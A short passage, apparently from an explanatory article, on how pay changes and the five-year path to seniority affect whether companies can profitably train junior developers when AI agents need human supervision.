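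Changes in pay could solve part of the problem. If the junior in the example accepted $70,000 a year, the company's loss would fall back to $30,000 and training would be profitable again, but only people who could afford to live on the lower salary could enter the profession. A shortage of seniors would also raise their pay and attract more beginners, but those beginners would take years to train. Feng and colleagues count a developer as senior only after at least five years of full-time work, so companies that hire too few juniors in 2026 will not run short of seniors as a result until about 2031. Companies deciding how many juniors to hire now have to guess how much supervision agents will need in the 2030s.
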